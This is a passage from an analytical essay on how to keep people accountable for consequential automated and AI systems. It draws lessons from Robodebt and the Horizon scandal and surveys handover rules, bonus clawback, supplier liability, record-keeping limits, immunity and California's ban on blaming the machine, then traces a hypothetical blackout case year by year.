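| What had others told them? | The February memo raised the legal problem, but the March proposal left it out | An adviser had warned the prime minister of possible flaws, and some senior Post Office staff knew of errors |
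| Who held the post when the harm was recognised? | In November 2019, Morrison was prime minister, but Withnell and Wilson had gone | In December 2019, a chief executive who had just arrived |
| Who paid or faced a penalty? | Taxpayers paid, 12 officials had breached their code of conduct, and two were found corrupt | Taxpayers paid, and police files are due in 2028 at the earliest |
| How long did answers take? | 8 years to the Royal Commission's report, and 11 to findings on the six individuals | 20 years to the High Court's ruling, and 26 to the inquiry's first volume |

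### How decision-makers became hard to hold to account

In each case, one document could have stopped much of the harm, but people inside the institution withheld it. The Ombudsman did not get the 2014 legal advice when it was first due, and convicted subpostmasters waited seven years for the barrister's advice of 2013. Both documents were on file, so better record-keeping would have helped little. The Ombudsman and the subpostmasters needed a right to see them that didn't depend on the goodwill of the people they were questioning.

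Staff turnover hindered the Robodebt investigation less than might be expected. Ten years after the approval, investigators examined all six referrals, but they could not examine Malisa Golightly, Withnell's superior, who had died. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Golightly had put unreasonable pressure on her staff to deliver the scheme on time. When it asked Campbell whether Golightly had told her that Social Services no longer saw a need for new legislation, Campbell could not remember.

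Responsibility for Horizon was also divided between the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. Fujitsu held the records of known errors and supplied expert witnesses, while the Post Office decided whom to prosecute. This meant the Post Office could say it had trusted Fujitsu, which could reply that it had prosecuted nobody. Robodebt had no comparable outside supplier, but the two departments left a similar gap in responsibility, because one ran the scheme and relied on the other for policy on the law.

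The Post Office denied for years that there was a problem with Horizon. A trade magazine published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, but the Post Office kept defending the system in court for another ten years. Each conviction also made the next one easier to obtain, because prosecutors could cite earlier guilty pleas and successful cases as evidence that Horizon worked.

English law made this worse. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule just as Horizon was reaching branches across the country. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster could challenge the presumption, but Fujitsu held the evidence she needed. Robodebt recipients had the same difficulty outside court, since they had to disprove an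 income average with payslips that might be five years old.

The Post Office held the subpostmaster personally answerable for every loss, though she could neither check nor correct the figure. This put her in a moral crumple zone like the night operator's.

### What explicit authorisation could have changed

Robodebt's approval involved a named minister and a committee able to refuse it, so requiring only names and signatures would have changed nothing. The approval lacked an accurate statement of scope and evidence from outside the project. A valid authorisation would have said that the system would calculate debts by averaging annual income, without staff first seeking better information. Anyone who read that could have asked whether this method was legal.

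The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks that competent independent legal advice would very probably have stopped the scheme from being approved without new legislation, and perhaps from being approved at all. It suggests attaching a formal written opinion from an independent lawyer to every such measure that goes to the cabinet committee. This is convincing, but Social Services already had legal advice in 2014, so the opinion must also reach the people who decide, and the project's supporters must not be able to remove it. By February 2026 the government had adopted the Royal Commission's recommendations on independent legal advice for budget proposals.

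Requiring a separate decision for consequential uses would also have separated Robodebt from the 50 other proposals before the committee. It deserved more of the committee's time than most of them because it was going to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had little chance of disproving the debt.

But Withnell could also have misled a more careful authoriser, at least until a lawyer looked at the actual design. A better approval in 2015 would not have guaranteed an honest reply to the Ombudsman in 2017 either. Ensuring an honest reply would have taken a duty to hand over the original file and a penalty for leaving things out of it.

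Horizon is a harder case because people went to prison as a result of later decisions to prosecute them, rather than the decision to buy the software. Software with occasional errors can be acceptable for running a post office if staff can investigate and correct them. The consequences become much more serious when prosecutors treat its figures as proof of a crime. Somebody approved each prosecution, but it is much harder to identify anyone who looked at the known bugs and decided that Horizon was reliable enough to be used as proof.

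An authorisation for that use could have required Fujitsu's error records, and required that every defendant receive a list of known faults. It could have lapsed when the new version arrived in 2010 and again when the barrister gave his warning in 2013. Whoever renewed it would have had to explain in writing why the evidence was still safe.

If that person had worked for the Post Office, though, refusing in 2013 would have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions her own employer had obtained, so she would have had a strong incentive to accept the evidence. An outsider would have had no earlier convictions to defend.

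## Legal and institutional means of keeping responsibility in place

Australian agencies could not discipline the Robodebt officials who had already left. British banks have the same difficulty with departing managers, and their regulators have written detailed rules for it. Other areas of law cover suppliers that fail, records that disappear and claims that expire. Most of these rules have time limits, and several of the limits run out before a slow harm appears.

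### When the authoriser leaves

When someone takes over a senior post at a British bank, the bank must take reasonable steps to give her all the information she could reasonably expect to need. Under the FCA's *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material*, this includes unresolved possible breaches of the rules and any concerns a regulator has raised. The material should contain "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures". The bank should also try to get the departing manager to contribute what he knows, for example in a handover certificate.

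The old director of the electricity agency might have written in a certificate that he had relied on the committee for everything about the sensors. His successor would then have known where to look for problems. But people don't like to list their own mistakes as they leave, and the FCA accepts that a certificate will sometimes be impractical, so an agency should also ask the departing director's staff.

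A bank hiring someone for a senior post must ask for references from everyone who has employed her in the past six years. The FCA's *SYSC 22 Regulatory references* requires a regulated employer to disclose anything from those six years that bears on her fitness for the job, and serious misconduct from any time. If the old employer later discovers something that would have changed the reference, it must tell her current employer, but this duty ends six years after she left. Under guidance added in April 2026, if she resigned during an investigation, the old employer shouldn't pass on mere suspicion, but it also shouldn't assume that her departure means it can say nothing.

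References put pressure on people who want another job in British finance, so they would have had little effect on the old director, who retired, or on the engineer, who went abroad.

Another change in 2026 could make it harder to tell who held which duty. Firms used to update a senior manager's statement of responsibilities whenever her duties changed. They now have up to six months to notify the regulator, and if the duties change more than once in that time, they need to send only the latest version, according to the law firm CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead*. A manager who was responsible for a bank's AI systems from March to June might never appear in the regulator's files in that role. A signed authorisation would at least record that she held the post on the day she signed it.

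### Pay that a bank can take back

Deferred pay gives a bank some financial leverage over people after they leave. At the larger banks, senior managers must wait for part of their bonus, and the bank can reduce that part if problems emerge before it pays them. Regulators call this reduction malus. Under clawback, managers have to return money they have already received.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s guidance *Remuneration* (2025) sets out the current minimum periods. A bank must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that for at least four years, so it must defer at least £468,000 of a £1 million bonus. The whole bonus remains open to clawback for seven years from the award. For a senior manager, the bank can extend this to ten years if it or a regulator has started an investigation, but it must notify her within the seven years, as the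 PRA's *Remuneration Structures* explains. Less highly paid staff face clawback for five years if any of their bonus was deferred and one year if none was.

Until October 2025 the most senior managers had to wait seven years for the last of their deferred pay, and received none of it for the first three. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the period to four years and allowed gradual payment from the start. The regulator justified this with an analysis of bad outcomes that had come to light in recent years, in which about 70% had emerged within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three.

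If the bank pays out the £468,000 in four equal parts, it has £117,000 left to withhold after three years, when more than half of the bad outcomes have yet to emerge. After four years it has nothing left to withhold from that bonus, although 30% of the outcomes are still to come. The analysis counted only outcomes that somebody had discovered, so it probably understates how long the slowest ones take to emerge.

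The regulators reply that other rules fill the gap. A bank can cut later bonuses for an earlier failure, and it should freeze payments to anyone under investigation. Both work well for a manager who has stayed. A manager who left five years ago earns no new bonuses from the bank, so the bank would have to recover money she may already have spent. The rules require it to make reasonable efforts to do so if there is evidence of misbehaviour, a material error or a serious failure of risk management. It must consider how close she was to the failure when deciding how much to ask for.

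That test suits an authoriser because she would not lose the money through bad luck alone. But few public agencies pay bonuses large enough for this to matter. An electricity agency that wanted to copy the banks would have to hold back part of its director's ordinary pay or pension, and might then struggle to find a good one.

### When the supplier is sold or fails

The sale of a supplier's business can leave the supplier unable to pay what it owes. If another company buys the supplier's shares, the supplier still exists and still owes what it owed before. But a buyer can instead take only the software, customers and engineers, and leave the debts with a company that has no money.

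American courts generally allow a company to buy another's business without its liabilities unless the buyer agreed to take them on, the sale was really a merger, the buyer is the old company under a new name, or the purpose was to cheat creditors. California's Supreme Court added another exception in 1977. Herbert Ray had fallen from a defective ladder made by a company that had since sold its business and dissolved. The buyer was making the same ladders under the same name in the same factory. The court held the buyer liable, partly because the sale had left Ray with nobody else to sue and partly because the buyer was profiting from the old company's reputation.

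This is a good rule for AI suppliers, whose valuable assets are easy to move. It would secure money for the families, but the buyer could not explain anything unless it had also received the test records. An agency's contract should therefore require the supplier to give those records to any buyer of the software or leave a copy with the agency.

Insurance can also outlast a supplier, but only if it is the right kind. Some policies cover claims made while the policy is running, and others cover harm that occurs while it is running. If the supplier of the switching system went out of business in the fourth year and stopped paying premiums, neither kind would cover a blackout in the sixth. The supplier would have needed to buy extra cover for later claims before it closed, and the agency should have required this when it bought the system.

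Insurers may also ask useful questions, because they have their own money at stake each time they renew a policy and an agency's internal reviewers do not. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Decker and Rauhut which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they govern risk, as well as by whether they meet the minimum legal standard.

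Some disasters are too large for any insurer to cover. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues think this helps victims get paid quickly, and suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to accept certification. They also note that a cap does not limit the harm. A developer with capped liability has less financial reason to worry about the worst outcomes, so the certification required for a cap would have to be demanding.

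Another approach is to collect the money in advance. American nuclear operators have to guarantee the cost of dismantling their reactors, often by paying into a trust that they do not control, so that the money is still there if the operator goes bankrupt. But the fund can fall short if the cost is underestimated. In 2022 a British parliamentary committee reported that taxpayers had put £10.7 billion into the fund for one group of nuclear power stations in two years, because the expected cost had risen so much.

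Set-aside funds suit predictable costs, such as the inevitable cost of dismantling a reactor. An agency could use them to store the records for 25 years or to keep enough people trained to run the network by hand. A blackout, however, may never happen. If every agency saved enough for its own worst disaster, most of the money would sit unused, so it makes more sense to share that risk through insurance.

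### Records and claims that expire

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale or into service. Each member state must also decide how authorities can access those documents if the supplier goes bankrupt or closes. But the supplier and the organisation using the system need only keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, which must be at least six months.

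After a blackout in the sixth year, investigators who moved quickly would find the logs from that night, but the logs from the first five winters might be gone, along with any evidence that the same sensors had frozen before. Keeping every reading for decades would be expensive, so an authoriser could require the agency to keep only records of faults, overrides and near misses for as long as the system runs.

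The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from the makers of defective products, including software, without proving negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* explains that a claimant has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible, which is fair to someone who takes years to discover why she is ill. But her right to compensation expires ten years after the product went on the market, even if she has discovered nothing by then. The limit is 25 years if medical evidence shows that the injury was slow to appear, according to the European Parliament's summary.

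The ten-year limit has long been controversial. In a case against the drug company Sanofi, one question before the EU's Court of Justice was whether the limit in the older directive denied people with progressive illnesses an effective remedy (EU Law Analysis, 2025). The longer limit resolves much of that problem for physical injury, but it would not help people whose losses were only financial, as they were for many victims of Robodebt and Horizon. A ten-year limit running from Horizon's launch in 1999 would have expired in 2009, the year a trade magazine first published the subpostmasters' stories.

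A substantial modification may bring an older product under the revised directive, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and the ten-year limit then runs from the modified version. AI suppliers update their products often, so some claims will remain possible for longer than the basic rule suggests, although lawyers will dispute which updates were substantial.

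A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* notes that member states may remove this defence. The supplier of the switching system could hardly use this defence, because disconnecting a sensor during the tests would have revealed the defect.

Suppliers can discard their records before the time limit for claims runs out. Someone with a slow injury can bring a claim in the 24th year, 14 years after the AI Act allows the supplier to discard its documents. Mondaq's *Product Liability Directive* advises companies to consider the 25-year limit when deciding how long to keep records. A careless company may prefer to destroy them, so the law should make every supplier keep its records for as long as anyone could bring a claim.

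### Reasons that nobody remembers

Even if an approval expires and each new director has to sign it again, people may renew it without thinking about it. British financial firms can now include the yearly certification of their staff in annual appraisals, according to Linklaters' *UK streamlines senior manager accountability processes*. That is sensible for staff certificates, but renewing the approval of a dangerous system needs a separate meeting.

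*The three-year test* (Shabad, 2026) proposes a way to check whether an organisation still understands its decisions. The test is whether a senior leader could defend the reasoning behind a significant decision three years later, under hostile questioning, without preparation or documents. Shabad argues that automation makes this harder because skilled staff start reviewing a system's recommendations instead of doing their own analysis, and those who remember why things were done retire. Even a complete audit trail may not show who understood a decision or who accepted responsibility for it.

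His main example is Danske Bank. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion flowed through its Estonian branch from customers who lived elsewhere, and much of it was suspicious. The chief executive resigned in September 2018, on the day the bank published its own investigation. Denmark's financial regulator had found that the board and executives could not answer several of its questions and said they needed to investigate further.

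Danske's leaders failed Shabad's test, but the case doesn't support his view of documents. By his account, the regulator found that they couldn't answer because the bank hadn't documented its decision-making well enough. Good minutes might have let them explain themselves, yet under his test they would have to answer without minutes. Automation didn't cause Danske's trouble either, so the case shows only that leaders can lose track of decisions, not that AI makes this more likely.

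Ruling out documents may also make a confident speaker with a poor memory sound more convincing than an honest one who says she would have to check. Three years is too short if banks discover more than half of their bad outcomes later than that.

A modified version would be more useful. Before an approval is renewed, an outsider could give the current office-holder the file and a day to read it, then ask her why her predecessor accepted the main risks. If she can't explain the decision from the file, either the file or the decision was inadequate, and the agency should find out which before her predecessor becomes hard to reach. This fits well with Shabad's own advice that boards should treat an experienced person's departure as an event to manage and ask what knowledge will leave with her.

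### When approval becomes a defence

An authorisation can give an excuse to the company that obtained it.

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure, and he sued its maker, Medtronic. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled against him because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter under its most rigorous procedure, and a federal statute barred states from adding their own safety requirements, including through lawsuits. A year later the court allowed a claim by Diana Levine, who had lost an arm after a drug injection. The same agency had approved the drug's warning label, but the law on drugs contained no similar bar. The court has also held that the lighter form of approval most AI medical devices go through gives makers much less protection.

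A reasonable argument for such a defence is that the agency has considered everyone who might use a device, while a jury sees one person the device injured and none of those it saved. This makes the jury especially prone to judging the decision by its outcome. But the agency's judgement depends on what the company told it and what anyone knew at the time. Under the EU's more cautious directive, a manufacturer has a defence if complying with the law *caused* the defect, but not merely because it complied.

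American military suppliers have a broader protection called the government-contractor defence. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned in 1983 after his aircraft crashed off Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

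The duty to warn is worth copying, because a supplier that hides a danger loses its protection. The first condition, that officials approved a "reasonably precise" design, is harder to apply to AI. A drawing can show which way a hatch opens, but officials who approve a target-recognition system may have specified only an error rate. If the system then makes a mistake that kills somebody, it is unclear whether their approval meets the condition.

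A licensing law for AI could protect a developer only against claims about risks that it disclosed and the authoriser accepted in writing. The developer would then want the statement of residual risk to be as full as possible. It might list every conceivable danger, so the authoriser should be able to send back a list that is too long to use.

### Authorisers who cannot be sued

If the supplier has a defence because the government approved its product, the injured person may try to sue the government. In the United States, she can sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence, but not for decisions that involve judgement about policy. Releasing a frontier model or fielding a new weapon would probably count as such a decision, so she could know who signed the approval and still have nobody to sue.

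The exception for discretionary decisions does not protect officials who ignore a mandatory rule. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family claimed that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. The government argued that licensing was a matter of discretion. In 1988 the Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed, because officials had no discretion to license a vaccine without the required data.

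The wording of an authorisation procedure has legal consequences. If an authoriser *must* see a test with each component disconnected, people harmed by an approval given without one may have a claim, but they probably have none if the rules are only that she *should consider* asking for it. Governments therefore have a reason to write vague rules. A legislature should nonetheless be specific at least about the evidence an authoriser has to see, and leave her free to judge what it shows.

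In Britain, Parliament has protected the financial regulators directly, so nobody can claim damages from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) over its regulatory work unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights. In 2016 the FCA authorised London Capital & Finance, which sold high-interest bonds to small savers. The bond sales were not a regulated activity, but the company used its authorised status to make them look safe. It collapsed in 2019, owing about £237 million to more than 11,000 people.

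The savers could not sue the regulator, the FCA, for poor supervision, but Elizabeth Gloster, a retired judge, investigated it and found serious failings. A parliamentary committee then questioned Andrew Bailey, who had run the FCA for most of the period and had since become governor of the Bank of England. Gloster told the committee she had been asked to remove statements holding particular people responsible. Bailey said he accepted responsibility and had objected to any suggestion of personal culpability. The government later paid most savers 80% of what they had invested, up to £68,000.

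Parliamentary questioning gave the savers an explanation that a court case might have taken much longer to produce. But a committee can't award damages, and it investigates what its members find important, so victims who are few, scattered or unpopular may never get a hearing. The savers also had no right to the compensation, which the government gave as a favour. The government called the case exceptional and did not extend the scheme to people who had lost money in similar companies.

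A permanent fund is better on this point because people know in advance that they can claim. The United States has compensated people injured by common vaccines this way since 1988, using a small tax on each dose. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless, so the fund pays without anyone having to explain why the vaccine was approved. If a government keeps its immunity for approving consequential AI, it should offer both a fund that injured people have a right to claim from and an inquiry they can demand without waiting for politicians to order one.

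### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a California civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, comes from a bill called AB 316. The bill's author, Maggy Krell, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

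The California bill is simple, but its effect is limited. A defendant can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether someone else was at fault. Late amendments clarified how the bill affects such defences and evidence (California Legislature, 2025). The injured person still has to prove her claim in the ordinary way.

Under the new rule, a company can't defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the machine acted by itself. It can still say that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the machine did, which is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and that seems right. With that defence barred, the company has to talk about its own foresight and precautions, for which an authorisation file would be the obvious evidence.

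### Promises that a company can rewrite

A company can change a voluntary commitment when it chooses, but a legislature has to act in public and by a vote to weaken its rules. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for its models. A new version, in effect from 24 February, dropped that pledge, and under it Anthropic would not pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors.

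A serious argument for the change is that if one developer stops alone, less careful developers may overtake it, and the public may be no safer. Anthropic also published the new policy, so anyone could compare it with the old one.

But the old pledge lasted less than three years after the company first published the policy in September 2023. Some harms from models approved under it may not appear until the 2030s. The people affected could ask why the company released a model in 2025, and could fairly judge its answer by what it was promising then, but they could not make it keep that promise for later models. The company was also most likely to drop the pledge when competition was fierce, which is when keeping it would have hurt the company most and mattered most to everyone else.

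A developer could make its commitments harder to abandon by attaching the current policy to each approval and agreeing to follow it for as long as the model is in use. It could also put the same conditions in contracts with large customers, who could then enforce them. Only a law or a licence could bind the developer for models it has not yet built.

### The electricity case, year by year

Suppose that the electricity agency had used all these tools from the start, and that the director retired in the second year, the engineer left in the third and the supplier sold its software business in the fourth.

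| Year | What happens | What keeps responsibility in place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The director signs | A dated file of evidence and reasons, with a copy outside the agency. Part of his pay is deferred, and he agrees to answer questions after he retires |
| 2 | The director retires | A handover certificate, and a new decision by his successor |
| 3 | The engineer moves abroad | A note of each important setting, why he chose it and how to contact him |
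| 4 | The supplier sells its software business and closes | A contract that passes the records and liabilities to the buyer, and insurance for later claims |
| 5 | The approval expires | An outsider questions the new director about the file before she can renew it |
| 6 | The blackout | An order to preserve all logs, and compensation from the agency without proof of fault |
| 7 | The inquiry | The old director's duty to attend, and a notice extending clawback before the seven years end |
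| 10 | Claims against the maker expire, unless a major update restarted the period | The copy of the file outside the agency |

Most of these tools would help the families only after the blackout. The exceptions are the new decision in the second year and the questions in the fifth, either of which might have led someone to notice in time that nobody had tested the system with a failed sensor. The engineer's note would have made that more likely by giving the outsider a sentence to ask about, such as "I gave priority to one type of sensor because it was the most accurate in the tests."

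The timing in the sixth and seventh years is tight. If the agency kept its logs for only six months, they could be gone before the investigation started. The agency would also have less than a year to begin an investigation and tell the former director that it might reclaim his pay. Two years before the blackout, he would have received the last of his deferred pay from the year he signed.

If the ice storm came in the twelfth year instead, the families would be in a much weaker position. Clawback would have ended, and so would their claims against the maker, because the exception for slow-appearing injuries would not cover deaths in a blackout. If the system had counted as high-risk, the supplier's duty to keep its documents would have lapsed too. The families would have to rely on compensation from the agency, on the old director if he was still well enough to talk, and on the file if someone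 had paid to store it for twelve years.
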